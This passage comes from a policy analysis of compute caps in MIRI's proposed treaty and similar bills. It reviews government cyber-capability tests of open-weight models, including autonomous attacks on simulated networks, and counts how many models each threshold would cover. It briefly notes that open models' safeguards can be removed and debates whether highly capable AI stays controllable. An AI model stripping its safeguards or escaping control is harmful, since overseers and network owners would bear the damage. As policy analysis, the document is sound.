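Legislators can also combine the two triggers, as Anthropic's draft bill would if it kept the financial tests in the framework behind it.

### Safety research under a halt

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, agrees with MIRI that the United States and China should slow the AI race, but it wants development to continue. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which the group calls Plan A, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe about a decade of slower, more transparent development to make AI safe and share its benefits. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, compares the plan to an arms control deal that still advances research on aligning and controlling AI.

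Supporters of this approach think a low cap would remove some of the best tools for safety research. More capable models could assist with research, and researchers could experiment on them to learn how advanced systems fail. A halt would give safety researchers more time but could make computing power, money and talented people scarcer. The ban on better training methods might also stop safety work that would improve a model's general abilities.

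How much the limits would hinder research depends on which models researchers need. Under the MIRI agreement, they could study today's strongest models but not train stronger ones or make large changes to old ones. MIRI invites exemptions for safety evaluations, and the governing body could allow other large experiments if independent experts confirmed they were necessary. Supporters of Plan A want such work to be a main purpose of the agreement rather than something researchers have to petition for.

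The underlying disagreement is about whether an AI system can be good enough to solve the hard problems in safety research and still be controllable. Supporters of Plan A think this is plausible and would increase capabilities step by step while their controls held. Supporters of a halt expect that a system capable of the hardest work would be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, the stronger models would be no use for the safety research that was supposed to justify building them.

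The length of the halt also matters. Critics point out that over several decades, countries might leave or governments might change. In war games, such agreements have often broken down. If an agreement had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. With a 2 percent yearly chance of collapse, those odds would be 82 and 55 percent. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why someone who expects safety research to succeed within a decade would not want a halt that has to last three decades.

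Critics also say that the MIRI agreement has no clear exit condition. Its defenders answer that the governing body can relax the rules once developers produce credible evidence of safety, and that better-informed officials should decide what evidence is enough. They add that the agreement allows a long halt but does not require one. A supporter of Plan A can reply that the governing body would then be approving gradual development, much as Plan A does, but after years of slower safety research. A more detailed exit rule would face the same problem as PauseAI's condition, because safety is hard to prove. Keep the Future Human, for example, would let an international agency raise the cap once there are "provable safety guarantees".

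### What happens when the cap ends

An overhang is a gap between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build. While a cap is in force, chips become cheaper and researchers may find better methods. When the cap ends, developers could use these gains all at once, and the sudden jump might be harder to control than steady progress.

The size of the jump depends on what else the agreement restricts. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given computing performance fell by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy 35 times as much compute after ten years. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow by another factor of 59,000, for a total increase of about two millionfold. That equals nearly six years of progress at the recent pace, when the compute used in the largest runs grew fourfold a year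 and methods improved threefold.

The MIRI agreement's main protection against this is its restrictions on research. If nobody developed better training methods, the increase after ten years would be 35-fold. If nobody improved chips or the way factories make them either, the cost of computing might hardly fall. But factories could keep making today's chips, and the stock would grow unless the parties also limited production. Monitoring would keep these chips from training forbidden models during the halt, but the chips would still exist when it ended.

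The parties could also raise the cap in stages, as Finke suggests, so that developers could not use the whole stock of chips at once. This works if governments agree to end the halt. If the agreement collapses in a crisis, each side has a reason to use its chips before the other does. The MIRI agreement requires a departing country to hand over or disable its large clusters, but it is hard to see who would force the United States or China to comply.

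Overhang is a problem for every cap that lasts. Under Aguirre's limit, unused computing capacity would build up once developers had reached 10^27 FLOP. A low cap makes the problem worse because the buildup starts earlier, though the strongest models from before the agreement remain in use, which narrows the gap between existing models and those the unused capacity could train. With no limit at all, the same capabilities would probably arrive sooner, so the overhang objection is strongest as an argument for a managed slowdown such as Plan A.

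### Whether a low number costs credibility

A reader of MIRI's post on its thresholds warned that officials might dismiss 10^24 FLOP because it is far below the thresholds for advanced models in EU and California law. A proposal to ban models that the law does not treat as risky can look extreme, and advocates might lose the influence they need for smaller measures. The reader, who attributed the current legal thresholds to political feasibility, still hoped the proposal would succeed. Governments' retreat from their own rules might even help by persuading people that a stricter halt was necessary while regulators worked out what to do. MIRI hopes its safety analysis will be useful to today's regulators as well as to future treaty negotiators.

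Bills with high thresholds have still been attacked, as Sacks's complaint about Anthropic's draft shows. SB 1047 applied only above 10^26 operations, and Aguirre considers it a light-touch bill, but he recalls that most AI companies opposed it publicly or privately. SB 53 kept that threshold with lighter duties and became law. Opposition therefore seems to depend at least as much on the duties as on the threshold, so a ban would probably meet opposition even with a high threshold. The planned Sanders and Casar bill names no FLOP figure, so its sponsors can at least argue for a ban without defending 10^24.

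Supporters of a halt doubt that Plan A would be much easier to pass. Plan A would also need cooperation between Washington and Beijing and close control of advanced chips, and governments that had accepted those terms might need to take only a few more steps to reach a halt. Voters who distrust the technology industry might even prefer a halt to a plan that automates much of the economy. Sceptics ask why a superpower would give up its lead.

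Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They wrote it for a future in which at least some world leaders already fear superintelligence, and in which countries that refuse to join would struggle to obtain AI chips. A low threshold might no longer look extreme then. There is little direct evidence on whether asking for a 10^24 FLOP threshold now brings that future closer or makes advocates easier to ignore. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public will respond only to concrete harm, so they recommend that companies report AI incidents now, before any government is ready to sign a treaty.

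## What models trained near 10^24 FLOP can already do

The 10^24 FLOP cap rests on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model with that much compute and the methods available when the agreement starts. To show where the cap would fall, MIRI compared it with two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them. The open models of 2026 are more capable, and several still took less than 10^25 FLOP to pre-train.

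### Compute and general ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The table lists each model's ECI and training compute. Epoch AI estimated most of the compute figures, but those for GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the two DeepSeek-V4 models come from the formula C = 6 × N × D, which leaves out post-training. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 40 billion active parameters (N) and 28.5 trillion tokens (D). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, and 13 billion and 32 trillion for V4-Flash.

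| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Formula | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, "confident" | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, "likely" | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, "likely" | 146.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, "confident" | 140.8 |
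| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, "likely" | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 6.8 × 10^24 | Formula | 146.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Formula | – |
| *Closed models for comparison* | | | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, "likely" | 126.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, "speculative" | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, "speculative" | 147.4 |

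GPT-4 took about five times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scores 20 points lower on the index. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores about the same as Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier and took an estimated 86 times as much compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 could be badly wrong, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 still took about nine times as much as Kimi K2.5. The index scores also have wide margins of error, which overlap almost entirely for these two models.

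V4-Flash is the closest of these models to the cap, at two and a half times the limit. DeepSeek reports that the V4-Flash base model, the version before post-training, beats the V3.2 base model on most benchmarks with about 60 percent of the compute. It also reports that V4-Flash matches GPT-5.2, a leading closed model of December 2025, on reasoning tests if it can write long chains of reasoning before answering. V4-Flash does worse on factual knowledge and on the hardest autonomous tasks. These are the developer's own results, and they measure general ability rather than danger.

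### Tests of cyber capability

The most direct evidence on danger comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it tested V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. It then found the closed models with the most similar results and counted the months between release dates.

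The first part of the study gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as analysing unfamiliar software, breaking encryption and exploiting flaws in websites. A technical person with little security training could solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest typically need an expert with at least ten years' experience. In the second part, models had to attack simulated computer networks without human help. AISI gives detailed results for one of these, "The Last Ones", which each model attacked ten times. It involves a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

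On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI concludes from these comparisons that open models are 4 to 7 months behind. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025, when R1 and gpt-oss-120b came out, had been 6 to 10 months behind.

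V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than that conclusion suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for cyberattacks even at the time. This matters for choosing a threshold because V4-Pro is the model with published training figures. GLM-5.2 produced the stronger results. If it has the same base model as GLM-5, which is unconfirmed, its pre-training took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

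AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. The networks also have no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It warns against drawing conclusions about capabilities other than cyber, and against using the gap to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

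A second government body, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared GLM-5.2 with those two models. Like AISI, CAISI found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber abilities are similar to those of Opus 4.6, but it found the model well behind the newer closed models. The table shows percentage scores. The closed models were tested with their outer layer of safeguards switched off.

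| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacking known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hard security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

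GLM-5.2 nearly matches the leading models on the science questions, which have been public for years, but is far behind them on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. A comparison based on well-known tests would therefore make GLM-5.2 look closer to the leading models than it is.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap in cyber ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. But it never gained full control of a target in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. *Assessing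 Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 had no verified successes on the company's harder set of challenges.

K3 has no published compute estimate, so its results cannot show what a training run of a given size can produce. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, has no published estimate either. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox, a browser that millions of people use, rather than on simulated networks. It developed the attacks from published security fixes before users received the updates, and did so for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

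### How far behind the open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones in general ability since January. The average difference was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated a lag of about three months.

Other measurements give a longer delay. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber ability. Most of this evidence fits a delay of about half a year, though the delay could grow if the jumps that closed models made in April 2026 prove hard to match.

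The delay is measured in time and cannot be converted into FLOP. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about a ninth to a twelfth of its estimated compute. Some of this reduction may come from distillation.

### Biology

There is much less evidence about biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more often, and in more detail, than American models. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the model answers rather than its ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models already outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and at solving problems in laboratory work. This does not show that open models reached the same level a few months later, and AISI warns against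 that kind of inference.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate what an attacker might do. It reported that even this version did not reach the "High" risk level in its safety framework. This result supports the assumption behind the 10^24 cap, but only for mid-2025 methods. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and the 2026 models in the table are considerably stronger.

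### The missing figures for closed models

The models that developers rate as most dangerous are closed. In its system card of February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, as a precaution, and in September it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the top level. Comparing their training compute with that of the open models would be the best test of where the threshold should be, but it can't be done, because the developers don't publish the figures and no reliable outside estimate seems to exist for a leading closed model of 2026. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without a compute figure. Its most recent estimates for leading American closed models are for Grok 4 and GPT-5, and it labels them speculative.

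When a developer discloses nothing about a model's training, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on inference compute. All the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models.

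It can be uncertain even which of two models used more training compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*, Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run. But two of its published estimates put GPT-5 slightly higher, at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP compared with 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5.

Without these figures, nobody can say whether a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would have been low enough to cover Mythos Preview. The cyber test results are consistent with a training run of either 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exceed the EU's threshold (10^25) but not California's (10^26), or 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would exceed both.

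The cause of the closed models' lead is also unknown. If Mythos Preview beats Kimi K3 mainly because Anthropic used far more compute, a cap would keep others from reaching its level for some time. If the lead comes mainly from better data and post-training, a developer who learned those methods might match Mythos Preview with a much smaller run, which would strengthen the case for the research ban that Scher and colleagues would add to the cap.

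### Too high and too low at once

The open models' results weaken the case for a high threshold. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks, and OpenAI had considered GPT-5.3-Codex risky enough for its "High" safeguards. If GLM-5.2 shares GLM-5's base, then pre-training of 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP was enough to reach this level on at least one kind of test. California's threshold is almost 15 times that amount. GLM-5.2 might also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, depending on how much compute went into post-training. V4-Pro is closer to the EU's threshold, and post-training worth just over 3 percent of its pre-training compute would take it past 10^25.

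The same results are evidence against a cap of 10^24 FLOP. V4-Flash was trained with 2.5 times as much compute as the cap would allow, GLM-5 with about 7 times as much and V4-Pro with 10 times as much. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match V4-Flash with 10^24 FLOP after ten months, GLM-5 after 21 months and V4-Pro after about two years. After the one or two years that MIRI allows for negotiations, a legal training run at the cap might produce a model about as good at cyberattacks as the open models of 2026. Faster progress would make this possible sooner.

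None of these tests shows that the bet has failed on MIRI's main concern, because a model that gets stuck halfway through an attack on an undefended network is very far from superintelligence. But a government that also wants to prevent cheap, automated cyberattacks would need a cap below 10^24 FLOP, perhaps well below it, and that would rule out a larger number of harmless models.

The tests also cover very little of what it would take to automate AI research, another of MIRI's worries. PortBench, a programming test, measures a small part of that work, and GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Mythos Preview on it. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but it is the result of only one test.

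### Leaving existing models in use

The website draft and the MIRI agreement would leave every model in the table in use, even with a lower cap. When Scher and colleagues published their agreement in November 2025, they said it would preserve access to "current, safe AI applications". Since then, the open models that such an agreement would leave in circulation have become better at attacking computer networks, and anyone with the parameters can remove their safeguards. They are also cheap to run. AISI calculates that, at the developers' prices, a full-length attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

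The drafters therefore concede that their cap cannot deal with misuse of today's models. Under the cap, a company could not train a new model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, however carefully it planned to test it, while criminals could go on using V4-Pro, which took almost five times as much compute. This is consistent with the aim of stopping progress towards superintelligence, but it is harder to defend to someone whose main concern is cybercrime.

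Open models released before an agreement would stay available permanently, so the longer governments wait, the more capable those models will be. If open models remain about half a year behind the best closed ones, an agreement that began in October 2027 would leave the public with roughly the abilities of the best closed models of spring 2027. To avoid this, governments would have to restrict the release of model parameters before they agreed on a cap.

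Existing models could also improve a little. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would let a developer train a model of GLM-5's size on roughly 400 billion more tokens. Smaller changes would need no approval. For example, GLM-5's developers trained it on 20 billion tokens to adapt it to a method of processing long texts that uses less compute. By the formula, which omits some of the work on long texts, that took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the amount at which the two drafts require permission. GLM-5.3 is an example of how much post-training alone can add, although Z.ai did not report in its statement how much compute it used.

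Leaving these models in use could also help defenders. AISI values the delay between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to fix their systems with the help of the strongest closed models before attackers have anything similar. That delay is now a few months. Under a cap, companies could keep offering their strongest closed models, but nobody could legally use 10^25 FLOP to train an open equivalent. Defenders might then keep their advantage for years instead of months, provided the closed models did not leak and methods did not improve enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP to match them.

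## What a low line would catch besides dangerous systems

A cap would have to be below 10^24 FLOP to stop new models as good at cyberattacks as the open models of 2026, and the lower the cap, the more harmless projects it covers. Critics of low thresholds object mainly to this breadth. Their objection is stronger at lower caps, because a training run of 10^21 FLOP costs about as much as a laptop, while one of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars.

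### Counts and costs at each line

The million-dollar figure comes from MIRI. It assumes October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chip, running at half capacity with 8-bit numbers. The other costs in the table are scaled from that figure in proportion to compute and leave out salaries, data and failed attempts. The times assume H100 chips running under the same conditions. The model sizes combine C = 6 × N × D with the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, so N is the square root of C / 120.

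| Line (FLOP) | Cost of one run | Time on one server with eight H100 chips | Parameters at 20 tokens each | Known models above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | $1,000 | 1.5 days | 2.9 billion | No count, but more than at 10^22 |
| 10^22 | $10,000 | 2 weeks | 9.1 billion | Hundreds (March 2024) |
| 10^23 | $100,000 | 5 months | 29 billion | At least 324 (May 2025) |
| 10^24 | $1 million | 4 years | 91 billion | 50 to 100 (mid-2025) |

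*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports a handful of models above 10^22 FLOP in 2020 and hundreds by March 2024. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) counts 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, fewer than half of which were prominent enough for Epoch's list of notable models. By comparison, Epoch AI has identified 33 models at 10^25 FLOP or more.

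All these counts are minimums, since they include only announced models and small models are often missed. The compute estimates are also rough. Epoch AI considers the figures it labels "likely" accurate to within a factor of ten, so a model listed at 3 × 10^23 FLOP could have taken as little as 3 × 10^22, well inside MIRI's licensing band, or as much as 3 × 10^24, three times the cap.

A low line covers many models from its first day, and a high line will also come to cover many if nobody raises it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow at an accelerating rate. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would instead cover a roughly stable 15 models a year. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from about 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030, which is about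 as many as Pistillo and colleagues reported above 10^23 FLOP when they wrote their article.

A line at 10^21 FLOP might catch even GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and released in stages because it feared misuse. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so its training passed 10^21 FLOP if it processed more than about 111 billion tokens. The dataset was 40 gigabytes of text, or very roughly 10 billion tokens, so reaching the line would have taken about 11 passes through it. OpenAI did not publish the number of passes. Twenty would give 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, while five would leave GPT-2 well under the line.

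### The number of approvals

In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues knew of 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have been. By May 2025, the combined total had risen from 167 to 324, although better searching probably explains part of the increase. Without exemptions, the MIRI agreement would have banned the 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP and required written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for the more than 200 others.

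The real number of approvals would be higher. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The MIRI agreement requires approval for every run above 10^22 FLOP, including post-training and large searches for good settings. A company preparing a run of 10^24 FLOP would probably want a trial at a tenth of that size, which would need its own approval. Companies that now train with 10^25 FLOP or more would also have to move their work into the licensing band.

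Pistillo and colleagues warn that a lower threshold burdens regulators as well as developers. They cite Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who thought that monitoring the compute of all AI models would produce too much information to be useful. For a treaty designed to stop superintelligence, this is also a safety problem, because inspectors who have to review weather models have less time to investigate an applicant who is hiding something.

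### Who trains at these scales

Rahman and colleagues counted 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP in spring 2024. Companies alone had developed 71 of them, companies and universities together six, universities alone two, and government institutions two. The complaint that licensing would burden academic researchers is therefore much stronger for a line at 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP than for one at 10^23.

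A university group with a single eight-chip server can reach 10^21 FLOP in a day and a half. Miotti's treaty would require the group to show that it follows safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The MIRI agreement would exempt the group below 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to train a model with nine billion parameters. This exemption is the drafters' main reply to academics and hobbyists, and it covers most of what either can afford. PauseAI's example threshold of one billion parameters is much lower.

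Publicly funded language models are more likely to exceed a low line. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon-180B with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In early 2024 it was the largest downloadable model known to Rahman and colleagues. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a multilingual model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula. Under a 10^24 cap, neither the UAE nor Switzerland could train such a model from scratch. The smaller version of Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and would need approval.

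Under the MIRI agreement, a country would not have to train a model from scratch, because it could use existing models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens of additional text, or one with 8 billion parameters on about 2 trillion. Training on up to a tenth as much text would need no approval. Many smaller languages do not have that much digital text, so a government that wants a chatbot to speak its language well could still get one.

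A government that adapts another developer's model instead of training its own inherits that developer's training choices. The Swiss developers of Apertus trained it from scratch partly so that they could document all its data and respect websites' opt-outs. Under a cap, a government could adapt only models that existed when the agreement began.

A low cap would also affect open-weight developers more now than in 2024. Rahman and colleagues found that 38 of the 81 models were downloadable, and 86 percent of those were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed most of them at the time, with a licence. The leading open models of 2026 used 2.5 to 10 times that much compute, so the same cap would now stop these developers' most important work.

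Pistillo and colleagues consider a line below the frontier "unwarranted at this time", because smaller general-purpose models have not yet posed extreme risks. They published this in 2025, before GLM-5.2 matched closed models that OpenAI had treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Their judgement no longer holds up well for runs just below 10^25 FLOP, but it still seems right for runs of 10^22 FLOP, which even Scher and colleagues describe as harmless so far.

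If MIRI is right that even the leading models do not yet pose the kind of danger its cap is meant to prevent, the cap would have blocked 50 to 100 models by mid-2025 without preventing any catastrophe. MIRI accepts this loss for the sake of a safety margin, but part of the loss falls on people who would have used those models.

### Four models that are not chatbots

In a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. MIRI cites her work when it concedes that FLOP only roughly tracks capability. The mismatch is clearest in models built for one purpose, because a compute threshold counts an operation used to learn a board game the same as one used to learn to write code.

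| Model | Purpose | Training compute (FLOP) | Miotti's treaty | MIRI agreement without an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Playing Go | More than 10^23 | Regulated | Needs approval |
| GraphCast (2023) | Forecasting the weather | About 10^22 | Regulated | Borderline |
| GAIA-1 (2023) | Simulating road scenes | 1.3 × 10^22 or more | Regulated | Needs approval |
| ESM3 (2024) | Designing proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

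The first two models that Rahman and colleagues found above 10^23 FLOP played Go. One of them, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, which the MIRI agreement explicitly counts as training. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, yet its training compute was in the same range as GPT-3's.

GraphCast, also from DeepMind, predicts the weather up to ten days ahead. Its developers trained it for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, each of which can perform 275 trillion operations per second. At full speed, the training run would use 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. At half speed, it would use 1.06 × 10^22, just above the line at which the MIRI agreement requires approval, and at a third of full speed it would fall below that line. A weather service training a similar model would have to apply for approval as a precaution if it could not predict how efficiently its chips would run.

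The British company Wayve built GAIA-1 to generate realistic videos of streets, which it can use to develop self-driving software. Training the main network took 15 days on 64 A100 chips. If the chips ran at half capacity, that is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting a separate network that turns the result into video. The MIRI agreement lists self-driving vehicles as a possible exemption, so Wayve might get easier treatment.

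ESM3, a 98-billion-parameter model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. The company reports using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, 7 percent above the cap. EvolutionaryScale could have stayed below the cap with slightly less training and probably lost little. A successor with ten times the compute would need an exemption, and Miotti's treaty contains none. The treaty would also make it illegal to keep ESM3.

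### What an exemption has to decide

The MIRI agreement allows two kinds of carve-out. One lets a project exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and the other creates a presumption that the Technical Body will approve a project between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues name safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and the Director-General may add other activities he or she considers safe. Either the United States or China can veto an exemption.

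The drafters chose to regulate by compute to avoid having to predict a model's abilities. An exemption for "safe" activities seems to require that prediction, but whether it does depends on what the official has to check.

Checking a model's declared purpose is easy but offers little protection. A company could describe a general language model as medical technology because doctors will use it, but that label would not make the model any less capable of writing malicious software. Driving is no longer a clear category either. In 2024, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built an experimental driving model called EMMA on top of Google's general-purpose Gemini. An exemption for everything useful to self-driving cars could therefore allow a lot of additional chatbot training.

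Checking the training data works better. A model that has seen only weather records cannot learn to write computer code or plan a cyberattack, and an inspector can establish this without predicting how good its forecasts will be. Pistillo and colleagues point out that verifying how much of a model's data comes from a particular field can be technically difficult, but inspectors under the MIRI agreement would see all the data and code, far more than an ordinary regulator would. A rule based on data would probably be enough for AlphaGo Zero and GraphCast.

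Training a model on narrow data does not guarantee that it is safe. ESM3's knowledge of proteins can help someone design a medicine or a toxin. President Biden's executive order applied more scrutiny to biological models by setting a lower reporting threshold for them. An official deciding on a larger ESM3 would have to judge how it could be misused, which the FLOP count was supposed to make unnecessary.

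The European Commission's test for a general-purpose model is based partly on whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. This excludes GraphCast, but Wayve designed GAIA-1 to accept text prompts and generate video. A larger version could meet that part of the test even though its only subject is traffic. Officials would then have to decide whether learning to simulate streets gives a model abilities that carry over to other tasks.

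Scher and colleagues could also narrow the agreement's definition of AI so that harmless systems would not need an exemption. They admit the current wording may be too broad and want a later draft to exclude "obviously-safe" systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition. But they also want the definition to cover new kinds of AI, in case developers try to escape the treaty by switching to methods it doesn't mention, and each exclusion makes such an escape a little easier.

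Carve-outs can therefore work without predicting capability when a model's data is narrow and its subject harmless. Dual-use science and applications built on general models would still require such predictions. Few models clearly qualify, at least above 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues classified 69 of their 81 models as language models and five as combining language and images. Only seven, or about 9 percent, had no training on language or text. A few of the language models dealt with protein sequences, and the share of specialised models is probably higher at lower compute, where much scientific work takes place. But most of the projects that a low line covers are ordinary language models, which a carve-out based on data would not exempt.

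### What a licence costs and who can pay

A licence with a fixed cost hurts small projects most. Suppose that preparing an application and hosting the inspectors costs $20,000. This would triple the cost of a training run of 10^22 FLOP, but add 20 percent to a run of 10^23 and only 2 percent to one of 10^24.

Waiting has a similar effect. A start-up with 16 H100 chips can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in a week, but under the website draft it might first have to wait 30 days for permission. The MIRI agreement sets no deadline. Researchers often choose their next experiment after seeing the results of the last one, so a month's wait before each run could limit them to about ten a year. A large company can submit many applications at once and work on something else while it waits.

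Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay that licences for AI models would concentrate power in the few companies able to obtain them. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047 would hold back open-source developers and academic research, even though the bill applied only above 10^26 operations. In autumn 2026, David Sacks made a similar complaint about the 10^25 line in Anthropic's draft bill. Their argument about fixed costs is stronger for a line at 10^22, because training runs of that size are so cheap, though none of the three was discussing such a line.

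Defenders of a low line can reply that the burden depends as much on what developers must do as on the threshold. A 2023 proposal from the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, started its lowest tier at 10^21 FLOP, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but relied on measures such as registration, reporting and audits up to 10^26 and considered prohibition only above that. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drafted a bill in 2024 that classed models below 10^24 FLOP as "low concern" and required permits only at higher levels. Registering a $10,000 run on a web form might take an afternoon. Waiting for two foreign governments to sign is a heavier burden, and the MIRI agreement requires it at 10^22 FLOP, a level at which it claims models are still harmless. The drafters want to use these runs to detect forbidden methods, but they could exempt developers who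 use a standard, published training recipe from most of the procedure.

A cap affects competition differently from a licence. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company with $10 billion could not legally train a larger new model than a start-up with $1 million. This would remove one of large AI companies' biggest advantages. Small companies might even do well in the licensing band if approvals were quick and cheap.

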